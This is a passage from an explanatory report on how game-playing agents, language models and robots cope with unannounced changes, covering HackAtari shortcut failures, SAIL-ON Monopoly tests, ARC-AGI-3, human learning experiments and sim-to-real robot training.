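| Breakout: new colours for paddle and ball | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

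IMPALA coped best of the six agents but still lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. People improved in 13 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chased them constantly, and clearly worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. Delfosse and colleagues suspect that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired or had memorised a safe route through the old maze, which would also have been a shortcut.

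PPO had a higher average raw score than people in 12 of the 15 original games. After the changes, people had the higher average in 12, and the two were nearly level in Boxing.

### Why Pong agents watched the opponent

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. The score in the table is the agent's points minus the opponent's. The built-in opponent moves its paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. The paddle's height therefore roughly matches the ball's, and agents learned to use the paddle to judge how high the ball is.

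HackAtari tests whether Pong agents rely on the opponent's paddle to track the ball by holding that paddle still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball moves as before and the opponent is easier to beat, but the agent can no longer infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Five of the six algorithms went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, so it evidently relied on the paddle much less.

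Researchers often look for such shortcuts with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's choice. In Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that plays properly. But the maps couldn't show how the network used the opponent's paddle, so the team had to alter the game to find out.

An earlier experiment is evidence that agents don't fail at the altered Pong simply because it is harder. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on the original game, where they averaged 16.0. Against the motionless opponent, the same agents averaged −12.6. In the notation of the first section, the performance gap $G$ is 28.6 points. PPO agents trained against the motionless opponent from the start reached 18.1, so the best possible controller in the altered game scores at least that much. No controller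 can score more than 21 in the original game, so difficulty accounts for at most 2.9 points of the gap. The remaining 25.7 points or more are the agents' brittleness $B$.

The collapse in Kangaroo has a different cause. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to her joey but also scores points by punching monkeys. PPO agents had learned to score points from the enemies but not to reach the joey, so they lost their source of points when HackAtari removed the enemies. The 2024 agents still scored zero when trained on the altered game. Without points along the way, an agent has to reach the joey by chance before it can learn that doing so earns points. The version without enemies was therefore harder for PPO to learn, although people found it easier to play.

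One remedy is to give the agent a list of objects and their positions, or a simplified picture of them, instead of the raw screen. This largely prevented the failures caused by colour changes. In Boxing, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1 when HackAtari recoloured the player, but a version that saw only the outlines of objects stayed at 96. Changes to the game's logic remained difficult. In the altered Pong, one object-based agent fell only from 19 to 17, while another fell from 19 to −20. Knowing where the objects are therefore does not stop an agent from using the wrong one. The most robust type, SCoBots, makes its decisions with readable decision trees and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games, but it was weaker to begin with, scoring 21 in the original Breakout against 391 for PPO with raw images.

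### What the human scores leave open

The human players were beginners. In Pong they lost badly both before and after the change. The study measures performance change as

$$\mathrm{PC} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|},$$

where $M$ is a player's score and $R$ the score from random button presses. Random play gets −20.6 in both versions of Pong. People went from 5.4 points above random to 8.4, a gain of 55%. DQN went from 39.6 above random to 5.6, a loss of 86%. The percentages are very far apart, but the final scores differ by less than 3 points. In Boxing people scored slightly worse than random play in both versions, so they had hardly any skill to lose.

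Part of the human gain may also come from practice. Everyone played the original game before the altered one, and no comparison group kept playing the original. People could also learn from their mistakes during the 15 minutes on the altered version, while the agents' networks stayed fixed.

Even so, the agents failed at easy tasks. The retrained PPO agent's performance shows that the altered Pong is easy to master, and in Freeway some agents could no longer cross a road with no moving traffic. But the experiment compared agents that had practised for 920 hours with people who had practised for less than one, so it doesn't show how a human expert would react to the same change.

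### Unannounced changes in Monopoly

HackAtari agents could not report that their game had changed. DARPA, which had organised the desert races, made such reporting part of the test in its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). According to DARPA's *SAIL-ON*, the agency started it because programs that master chess and Go adapt poorly to the constantly changing conditions that troops face. The test domains included board games, image and document recognition, and simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart.

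In the Monopoly tests, an outside team submitted an agent, which began a tournament under the normal rules. At some point the evaluators changed the game without saying so and kept the change for the remaining games. According to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), the evaluators kept the program that generated the changes secret so that nobody could prepare for the changes. The agent had to signal when it was confident that something had changed. The evaluators scored whether and how quickly it signaled, and how its share of wins differed before and after the change.

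DARPA's *Program Metrics* also lists a condition in which the evaluators tell the agent about the change. Comparing results with and without this information can show whether an agent failed to notice the change or noticed it but couldn't work out what to do. McCarthy had worried most about the failure to notice.

In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), a planning agent played against three standard opponents. It won 76% of games under normal rules, where four equal players would each win 25%. The results after a change varied widely:

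| Type of change, hardest version | Agent detected it | Agent's win rate | Best competitor's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New class of object | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| New value for a property, such as a price | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| New representation of the game | 32% | 82% | 68% |

Detecting a change was quite different from coping with it. The agent detected only a third of the hardest changes in representation but won more often than usual after them. It detected nearly half of the hardest changes that introduced a new class of object, but its win rate after them was close to chance. Another Monopoly agent, in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021), detected 73.8% of secret changes with no false alarms. Its win rate did not always fall when it missed a change, evidently because some changes did not require a new strategy.

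Win rates, like RoboCup results, depend on the opponents. A new rule that makes three simple opponents play worse raises the agent's share of wins even if the agent has learned nothing. In one set of medium changes to properties, the planning agent won 94% of games, well above its normal rate. It may have adapted very well, or the changes may have hurt its opponents more.

### Games the program has never seen

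*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) went further, arguing that agents should face rapid rule changes with no warning, no earlier data and no model of the game. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty that can't be expressed as probabilities. By then many researchers were testing large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can reason about a new situation without retraining, but the results were poor. In *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), the small model GPT-4o-mini failed most levels of 118 simple games. *AI GameStore* (February 2026) reported that the best model it tested scored less than a tenth of the human median over 100 new games.

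Julian Togelius of New York University had worked on such tests for more than a decade. In a 2026 paper, he and his colleagues argue that reinforcement learning masters one game but loses flexibility, while planning programs need a fast and accurate simulator, which most games don't offer, according to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*. Language models have learned from text and lack experience of acting and seeing what follows. When they do play well, it is often because engineers have built tools around them for that game. Togelius and his colleagues predict "almost certain failure" for a language model in an unfamiliar game, in a passage quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*.

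Results from the following months contradict that prediction for at least one kind of game. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a program needs compared with a person, and each level counts as

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{program's actions}}\right)^2\right),$$

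so a program that needs ten times as many actions gets 1% for the level. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 97.1% on a known game with tools that engineers had built by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This was just the dependence on custom tools that Togelius and colleagues describe.

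In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. In that run, its provider's software preserved the model's internal reasoning between steps, but the model had no game-specific tools. With only the notes it chose to write for itself, it scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in a run with preserved reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By November three companies had models above 97%, and GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

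As a game became more complicated, Astra also built on what it had learned. In a separate setup where it could write and run code, it played a maze game with guards. It began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and later one for moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened, which is a way to detect a wrong rule.

Togelius and colleagues proposed a much broader test, in which a system must play any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store after no more practice than a person needs. No system has passed it yet. ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic and don't advance until the player moves. Astra also finished the three-dimensional puzzle game Portal in September 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* explains that the game was paused while the model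 was thinking, so about 2 hours of play took 24. A robot can't pause a falling cup while it works out how to catch it, so for robots these results show progress in working out new rules but give little evidence about acting on them in time.

### What people bring to a new game

People learn new games quickly too, and a few experiments have examined why. For *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited people online to play four Atari games that were new to them. The researchers told them only which keys they could use. All four groups did better than random play within a minute, and in three games people reached the level of DeepMind's professional tester within 15 minutes. People took only minutes to pass the score that an agent related to DQN had after 46 hours of play, the earliest point of comparison.

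Tsividis and colleagues themselves call that comparison unfair, because people start with a working visual system and the network has to learn one from scratch. The comparison with the professional tester also favors the human players, because their curves show each player's best score so far, which can only rise, while the tester's level is an average over about 20 games.

The team then looked for the source of this speed in Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. Separate groups played under different conditions, and the researchers compared scores in the very first game:

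| Condition | Average first score |
|---|---|
| Normal | 356 |
| Animals blurred beyond recognition | 417 |
| After watching a good player for a minute and a half | 1,144 |
| After reading the instruction manual | 1,848 |

Blurring made no significant difference. Knowing what a bird is hardly helps in Frostbite, where birds push the player around. The manual helped most, though it contained no examples of play to copy. Tsividis and colleagues take this as a hint that people build a model of how the game works and plan with it. The result also shows how much an agent gains from being able to use rules stated in words, but a DQN agent has no input for a manual.

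Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, removed much more of what people recognise. They built a simple platform game with ladders, a key and dangerous objects, then made versions that behaved identically but looked different. In some, plain patches replaced the pictures of objects. In others, ladders no longer looked climbable, or two pieces of the same platform no longer looked alike. People finished the original in about two minutes but needed more than twenty when several kinds of cue were removed together.

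This is consistent with the blurring experiment, because Tsividis and colleagues blurred the animals but left the water, the floes and the igloo clear, so players still saw separate objects on recognisable ground. Dubey and colleagues found that such general expectations matter most, for instance that objects are worth investigating and that things which look alike behave alike. Most of the masked versions hardly slowed a reinforcement learning agent, which did not have these expectations. People's speed in a new game therefore depends partly on whether its designers have made familiar objects, such as ladders, easy to recognise. A household robot works in rooms that people have furnished for themselves, so it would benefit from the same knowledge.

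### A push on the arm

People also adapt to changes in physics, but they need practice. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994), in *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, had people hold the handle of a robot arm and reach for targets. The robot then began to push the hand with a force that depended on its velocity $v$,

$$F = Bv,$$

where $B$ is a fixed matrix that sets the strength and direction of the push. The force is zero when the hand is at rest, so people could not feel it before they moved. At first the push bent their movements badly off course. Over hundreds of reaches, the paths became nearly straight again.

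The researchers sometimes switched the force off without warning. The hand then went off course in roughly the opposite direction, because people had learned to push against the force. Removing the force made the task easier, as the motionless opponent did in Pong, but it still disrupted a trained performance.

The people in the reaching experiments also made errors after the change, but they kept learning and began to correct themselves again. If, for illustration, each reach removed a tenth of the remaining error, half of the error would be gone after about 7 reaches and nine tenths after 22. The HackAtari agents would have made the same mistake in the thousandth altered game as in the first, because playing those games could not change their networks.

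### When experts lose more

In *Expertise and Intelligent Thinking*, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg (1989) studied how extensive practice under old rules affects people when the rules change. Expert and novice bridge players played against a computer under altered rules. Superficial changes, such as new names for the suits, did little lasting harm. A deeper change made the player of the lowest card in each round, or trick, lead the next one, instead of the trick's winner.

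The deeper change hurt experts more than novices. Experts plan several tricks ahead and often win or lose one on purpose so that the player they want leads the next, and those plans no longer worked under the new rule. Novices mostly think about the current trick, so the change disrupted fewer of their plans.

Experts also had more skill to lose, so a larger drop doesn't mean they played worse than novices after the change. The percentages in the Atari study have the same problem. Even so, the bridge result weakens the claim that people adapt where machines don't. Long practice under fixed rules can make people depend on those rules, much as 920 hours of Pong made agents depend on the opponent's paddle. The comparison is limited because bridge experts rely on a real rule of the game, while the Pong agents relied on an accidental pattern in the opponent's movement, and because people can read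 the new rule before they play.

### Making the comparison fair

Prior experience is the hardest thing to equalise between people and learning agents. A person who tries Frostbite for the first time has had years of practice at seeing and moving, while an untrained DQN agent has had none. After training, the agent has far more experience of this one game, having played it for hundreds of hours. Experimenters can't remove what a person has already learned, but they can test human experts as well as beginners, and train agents on many other games first. Comparisons of machines with human drivers or drone pilots have the same problem, since the people have usually seen many more roads or tracks.

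Both sides also need the same amount of practice after the change. If the test is zero-shot, only the first attempt should count for people as well. If people get 15 minutes, the program should get 15 minutes too and be free to update itself. A second group should meanwhile continue with the old game. With $S_1$ as the score before the change and $S_2$ as the score after it, the effect of the change is

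$$\Delta = (S_2 - S_1)_{\text{changed}} - (S_2 - S_1)_{\text{unchanged}}.$$

If players of the altered game improve by 40 points and players who keep playing the original improve by 30, only 10 of the 40 points are due to the change.

The choice of changes can decide how people and machines compare. For their human study, Delfosse and colleagues picked changes that hurt most agents and that they expected people to handle. This suited their aim of showing that difficulty did not cause the agents' failures, but it makes results from the 15 games a poor estimate of how people and machines compare on changes in general. The masked platform game slowed people about tenfold and barely affected the learning agent, so it would give the opposite impression. A fairer test would have a third party draw changes at random from a list fixed before either side plays. SAIL-ON's secret changes came close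 to this.

ARC-AGI-3 meets some of these conditions. People and programs both play each game for the first time, and the test counts the actions of both. Its designers kept only games that people had been able to solve, which favours people and makes Astra's advantage in actions more convincing. But the program had no time limit on its moves, and the test measures how fast a player learns a new game, whereas a bridge expert playing under altered rules must also unlearn an old one.

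## Training in simulation for the real world, 2017 to 2026

A walking robot that learned through 920 hours of practice, as a game agent can, would fall thousands of times and could damage itself. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, estimate that a real machine typically needs weeks or months of trial and error to learn a complex skill, and may move chaotically while learning. Most roboticists who use reinforcement learning therefore train the policy in a simulator and then copy the network to the robot, a method known as sim-to-real transfer.

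Simulation is also fast. Hwangbo and colleagues' simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time on a personal computer, and none of their training runs took more than eleven hours. A simulator also gives the training program exact values for things that a robot can't measure directly, such as the friction of the floor. The drawback is that the whole training distribution comes from an imitation of the world, and the policy doesn't run in the real one until after training.

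### Where simulators go wrong

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulator and the world, from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's rewards in the simulator and in the world. The performance gap is $G(\pi)$ from the first section, with the simulator as $D_{\text{design}}$ and the world as $D_{\text{use}}$. An error in the simulator matters only if it affects what the policy does or what happens as a result, so a robot without a camera can train on a floor of the wrong colour.

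Contact is among the hardest things to simulate. When a fingertip presses on a cup, the skin deforms, and the contact can switch between sticking and slipping. To save computing time, most simulators treat both bodies as rigid and replace the area of contact with a few points. They also simplify friction, which in reality varies with speed and is hard to measure.

Simulated motors usually deliver the commanded force at once. Real ones have friction and some play in their gears, and they get weaker as the battery runs down. On a real robot, commands and sensor readings pass through several layers of software and electronics, each of which adds a delay. With a delay of a tenth of a second, a robot moving at 5 metres a second travels half a metre before it responds. Simulated camera images often lack lens flare and the distortions that movement causes.

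### How training exploits an error

These errors do more damage than random noise would, because training searches for whatever earns the most reward in the simulator. Let $\varepsilon(\pi) = J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ be the amount by which the simulator overrates a policy. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy in the simulator and $\pi^*$ the best in reality. Since $J_{\text{sim}}(\hat\pi) \ge J_{\text{sim}}(\pi^*)$,

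$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon(\hat\pi) - \varepsilon(\pi^*).$$

The left side is the performance the robot loses by training in the simulator. If the simulator overrates every policy by the same amount, the right side is zero and the robot loses nothing. Errors do harm only when they favour some policies over others.

Suppose the simulated floor gives too much grip to a foot scraping sideways. An ordinary gait scores 80 in the simulator and 78 on the real floor. A gait that pushes off by scraping scores 90 in the simulator but 30 on the real floor, where the feet slip. Training picks the scraping gait because it scores higher in the simulator. Over billions of simulated steps, training can by chance find a gait that exploits the flaw and then reinforce it, even if no engineer knows the flaw exists. The result resembles a shortcut, except that the policy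 relies on false physics rather than a misleading cue.

Engineers can discourage such tricks by penalising the movements they involve. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a four-legged robot with penalties for energy use, hard impacts, jerky forces and slipping feet, and found the energy and impact penalties critical for realistic gaits. But when all the penalties were at full strength from the start, the simulated robot learned to stand still, so the team had to begin with weak penalties and increase them gradually.

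### Measuring the real robot

One remedy is to correct the simulator, which engineers call system identification. They send a series of commands to the real robot, record how it moves, and replay the same commands in the simulator. An optimization program then looks for the simulator settings $\xi$ that make the two recordings agree:

$$\hat\xi = \arg\min_{\xi} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\| x_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi) - x_t^{\text{real}} \big\|^2.$$

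In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers fitted the joint friction, motor inertia and motor delay of a simulated robot arm to the real one, after which the simulated joints stayed within 2 degrees of the real joints on average. They also had to match the software. The simulator by default calculated the arm's motion at the centre of mass of each segment, which the real controller did not necessarily do, and this caused subtle errors. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a simpler procedure for a robot hand. The researchers tested one motor on a pendulum and used its values for all 16. They found the delays by playing the same movement on the real and simulated hands and shifting the recordings in time until they matched.

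Fitting a simulator's settings works only if its equations have the right form. The four-legged robot ANYmal has springs in its joints, and no sufficiently accurate formula for them existed. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network on recordings from the robot to predict the force each command would produce, and put it inside an otherwise ordinary simulator. The policy they trained in this simulator worked on the real robot without further adjustment. Its average speed was 2.2% off the commanded speed, an error 1.1% higher than in simulation. It also beat the robot's previous speed record by 25%.

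For *KlaskTron* (2026), a platform on which learned policies compete physically, researchers trained a similar network on only 12.5 minutes of recorded motor data. Policies trained with this network transferred without any randomization, while policies trained with randomized settings and idealized motors failed.

Measured values can go out of date as gears wear and batteries age. Kumar and colleagues also object that engineers have to collect new data for every new setup. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) adds a control layer that makes the real motor behave like the simulator's ideal one, rather than adjusting the simulator to match the motor. This works only for movements within the motor's speed and force limits.

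### Randomizing the simulator

Domain randomization, which spread through robotics from 2017, does not require exact settings. At the start of each simulated run, the program draws new ones from a distribution $p(\xi)$, and training looks for the policy with the best average:

$$\pi_{\text{DR}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\pi, \xi)\big].$$

The settings may include masses, friction, motor strength, delays and sensor noise. *Physical AI* (2026) cites HoST, a training method for humanoid robots that shifts the robot's centre of mass by up to 3 centimetres and delays its commands by up to 100 milliseconds. A trick that depends on one exact friction value will fail in most runs, so it no longer produces the highest average reward.

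The same method works for images. In 2019 OpenAI trained a network to estimate the orientation of a Rubik's cube from simulated images. Without randomization, its error was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. When the team varied the lighting, materials and camera positions in the simulation, the error rose to 6.5 degrees on simulated images but fell to 7.8 degrees on real ones.

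Randomization can vary only what the simulator contains. If the simulated motors have no delay, varying the friction will not prepare the policy for one, which may be why randomization failed in *KlaskTron*. Most teams therefore combine the two remedies. *AdaDexTrack* (2026) measured the joints of a robot hand and randomized them only slightly, but varied the mass and friction of the objects widely because these differ from one object to the next. The racing drone Swift relied instead on simulator corrections learned from real flights.

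### A robot that must stop within 2 metres

A simple example shows what a wide range costs. A wheeled robot has to be able to stop within 2 metres at any time. If it brakes as hard as the floor allows, its stopping distance from speed $v$ is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g = 9.81$ m/s². With $d = 2$, the highest safe speed is $v = \sqrt{4\mu g}$. For a floor with friction 0.8, this is 5.6 metres a second.

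| Friction | Stopping distance at 5.6 m/s | Stopping distance at 4.0 m/s | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.00 m | 1.00 m | 5.6 m/s |
| 0.6 | 2.67 m | 1.33 m | 4.9 m/s |
| 0.4 | 4.00 m | 2.00 m | 4.0 m/s |
| 0.2 (ice) | 8.00 m | 4.00 m | 2.8 m/s |

A robot tuned for friction 0.8 breaks the rule when friction drops to 0.6. Its makers could train it on all values from 0.4 to 0.8, with a penalty for overrunning so large that the policy has to be safe on every floor in the range. If the policy can't tell the floors apart, it must keep to about 4.0 metres a second everywhere, which is 29% slower than necessary on a floor with friction 0.8.

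A robot that senses friction can use the right-hand column. It needs 64 seconds in total to cross 100 metres of each of the first three floors, while the cautious robot needs 76. This is the advantage of adaptive behaviour described in the first section, but it doesn't account for measuring the friction, which requires the robot to brake or slip a little. If it rolls at full speed from a floor with friction 0.8 onto one with 0.4, it needs 4 metres to stop, even if it estimates the new friction accurately a moment later.

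On ice, the robot that was safe down to a friction of 0.4 needs 4 metres to stop, twice the limit. Sensing friction may not help here. If the estimator has only trained on values from 0.4 to 0.8, it may well output 0.4 on ice, and the robot using it will also drive at 4.0 metres a second. The makers could extend the training range down to 0.2, but a robot with a single fixed speed would then be limited to 2.8 metres a second on every floor, half the speed that the floor with the most grip allows. An adaptive robot would have to drive this slowly only on ice.

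### The cube-solving hand

At OpenAI, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) took randomization much further in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. Their policy controlled a five-fingered hand that had to turn the faces of the cube and flip it over without dropping it. Existing software worked out the moves, so the experiment tested only handling. The policy trained for months on about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

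Choosing the ranges by hand had taken the team months in an earlier project, so they automated it:

1. Training starts in a single simulated environment, with settings measured on the real hand.
2. From time to time, the program fixes one setting at the edge of its current range, draws the others at random, and records how well the policy does.
3. If the average result there is above an upper threshold, the program widens the range at that edge. If it is below a lower threshold, the program narrows it.

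The ranges widened as the policy improved. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres.

The best evidence for wide ranges comes from a simpler task, turning a solid block to a series of given orientations. Two policies trained for the same length of time with the same amount of computing power. The one with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes in a row in simulation, out of a possible 50, but only 2.7 on the real hand. The one with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand, a difference that the simulation scores did not predict. The team also retested its policy from the earlier project. Its average on the real hand had fallen from 18.8 successes to 4.0, presumably because the engineers had since modified the hand and its surroundings.

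The team tested each policy on the cube in ten trials, using a fixed sequence of 43 flips and turns, equivalent to solving a thoroughly scrambled cube. The best policy completed half the sequence in 60% of trials and all of it in 20%. A policy with hand-chosen ranges never got halfway. In these trials, sensors built into the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the cameras had to supply the angles too, the best policy got halfway in 20% of trials and never finished. These percentages are all rough because each is based on only ten trials.

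The researchers also disturbed the hand in ways it had not trained for. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand still managed several flips and turns in each case, but the team did not measure how much worse it performed.

Tests in simulation showed that the policy used its memory to adapt. The first flip of a run took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones took about 4. When the researchers disabled a random joint after the tenth flip, failures rose sharply and then declined, even though the policy's weights stayed fixed. A second network, given the policy's internal numbers, classified the cube as larger or smaller than average with more than 80% accuracy. For the cube's mass, its accuracy was only 50 to 60%, perhaps because mass matters less for turning a face.

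### Inferring the ground from half a second of walking

Kumar and colleagues explicitly trained a policy to infer physical properties, which OpenAI's policy had learned to do without specific training. Their method, rapid motor adaptation, is based on the fact that a robot's joints never move exactly as commanded, and that the difference depends on the ground, the load and the motors.

Training has two phases. In the first, the policy receives the true physical properties $e_t$, which the simulator knows. These are 17 numbers, including friction, payload and the strength of each motor. An encoder network $f$ compresses them into eight numbers, and the policy uses these to choose its action:

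$$z_t = f(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t).$$

A real robot doesn't know $e_t$. In the second phase, another network $\phi$ therefore learns to estimate $z_t$ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50}, \dots, x_{t-1}, a_{t-50}, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat z_t$ and $z_t$. If the simulated robot walked with the true $z_t$, $\phi$ would be trained only on good walking and would not learn what to do after a stumble. The team therefore had the robot walk with $\phi$'s own estimates, which are poor at first. $\phi$ does not have to identify each property separately, so it can treat a heavy load and weak motors as the same if they require the same correction.

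In simulated tests, the physical properties went slightly beyond the training ranges and changed about once a second. A policy trained only by randomization succeeded in 62.4% of runs, and rapid motor adaptation succeeded in 73.5%. A policy that received the true values of the properties succeeded in 76.2%, so rapid motor adaptation achieved about four fifths of the gain from knowing those values. A version that estimated the 17 properties directly succeeded in 56.5% of runs, fewer than the policy trained only by randomization.

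The team then ran the policy on a real 12-kilogram robot without further training. With plastic wrapped round its feet, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. When it started to slip, the estimate $\hat z_t$ changed and stayed changed after the robot recovered its rhythm, because the floor was still slippery. The robot also carried up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate, although it had trained with no more than 6. With the estimator switched off and a load above 8 kilograms, it rarely fell but no longer moved forward. Most of the indoor tests had only five trials each.

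Half a second is fast enough for this robot because its training rewarded speeds only up to 0.35 metres a second. At that speed it covers about 18 centimetres while the estimator collects its data. The wheeled robot from the stopping example, at its top speed, would cover 2.8 metres in the same time, which is more than its stopping distance. The walking robot had no camera, so a sudden drop on a staircase could make it fall before it had any data to adapt to. It got down the steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials.

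### Damaged and unfamiliar bodies

A policy may be able to detect a slippery floor from half a second of motion, but it may need longer to identify the kind of body it is controlling. For *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy at the company Skild AI on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them with wheels. The policy can use up to about 18 seconds of its past, and it keeps this memory after a fall, so a failed attempt can inform the next one.

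The researchers tested the policy in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that it had not trained on, and scored how far each robot got towards a goal on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, compared with 0.99 for policies trained separately on each robot. Another policy, which received a description of the robot's body but had a memory of only about one second, averaged 0.78, so a longer memory helped more than a description of the body.

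On real robots, the team changed the body during or before the walk:

- When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after 2 to 3 seconds.
- When they locked the wheels of a rolling robot, it switched to walking. It went back to rolling when they released the wheels.
- When they removed a robot's lower legs, it stepped on the spot for 7 to 8 seconds before it found that large swings of the thighs moved it forward.
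- When they made a robot balance on two legs without ankle motors, it fell at first but walked steadily on the third attempt.

None of the 100,000 training robots had three legs, so the policy did work outside its training range. But the training robots varied so widely that a three-legged robot differed less from them than ice differs from ordinary floors. The real-world tests were also demonstrations without success rates. Training took 500 times as much computing as a policy for a single robot, and the researchers had to design the generator of random bodies by hand, which they note may be difficult for other kinds of task.

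### Why sprinting is easier than holding a cup

On 25 August 2026 a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds. The next day the robot Tiangong Ultra won the final in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). The best time at the previous year's games was 21.50 seconds, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026). In April another humanoid had run a half-marathon autonomously in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026).

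These times show how much the motors, legs and balance of humanoids have improved, but a flat indoor track tests very little adaptation. The robot that ran 8.86 seconds hit a padded barrier at the finish and fell, with sparks flying from its waist. It averaged 11.3 metres a second. At that speed, even a robot that brakes perfectly needs about 8 metres to stop on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.8. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, says in ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026) that the harder questions are whether robots can stop safely, recognise unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

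Running and dancing transfer well from simulation because the simulator mainly has to model the robot's own body, which engineers can measure. Brian Machado, who runs Bracket Bot, explains in Understanding AI (2026) that "the floor doesn't do anything." The movements in a dance are also fixed in advance. By contrast, a pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water each respond differently when a robot picks them up, so the simulator needs a good model of each.

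Small errors also matter more in a grasp. If a foot lands a centimetre off, the robot can usually correct with the next step. To hold an object of mass $m$ between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least

$$N = \frac{mg}{2\mu}.$$

To hold a 300-gram cup between two fingers, a robot must press with at least 2.9 newtons per finger if the coefficient of friction is 0.5. If the real coefficient is 0.4, it needs 3.7 newtons, and a policy that has learned to press with 3 will drop the cup. The robot could press much harder to be safe, but that might crush a paper cup. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports that small errors in contact settings often make the simulated motion unrealistic, even with domain randomization.

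A person who feels a cup slip will tighten their grip. Robot hands can have touch sensors too, but *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) explains that simulators simplify contact so much that policies do not learn to use touch well. Some teams change the real contact surfaces instead. *AdaDexTrack* used high-friction tape on both the fingertips and the objects because it led to fewer failures. This helps in a laboratory, but a household robot would have to handle untaped objects.

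Handling objects usually also requires a camera, since the robot has to locate the object. Kumar and colleagues' walking robot needed only sensors in its own body, whose readings are easier to simulate than images.

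## Drone racing against human champions, 2016 to 2026

A racing drone needs a camera to find its way, and it flies close to its physical limits. Human pilots wear headsets that show the view from the drone, and they steer four-rotor drones through a course of square gates at more than 100 kilometres an hour. Autonomous drones fly the same kind of course. Their makers usually know the course beforehand, so they can build a controller that works only for that course.

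The first autonomous racing drones were slow. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports a top speed of 0.6 metres a second at a 2016 contest in Daejeon, South Korea. In 2019 the winner of AlphaPilot, a contest with a million-dollar prize, averaged 6.8 metres a second. Even then, the two best teams took almost twice as long as a professional pilot to complete the track.

### How Swift found its way

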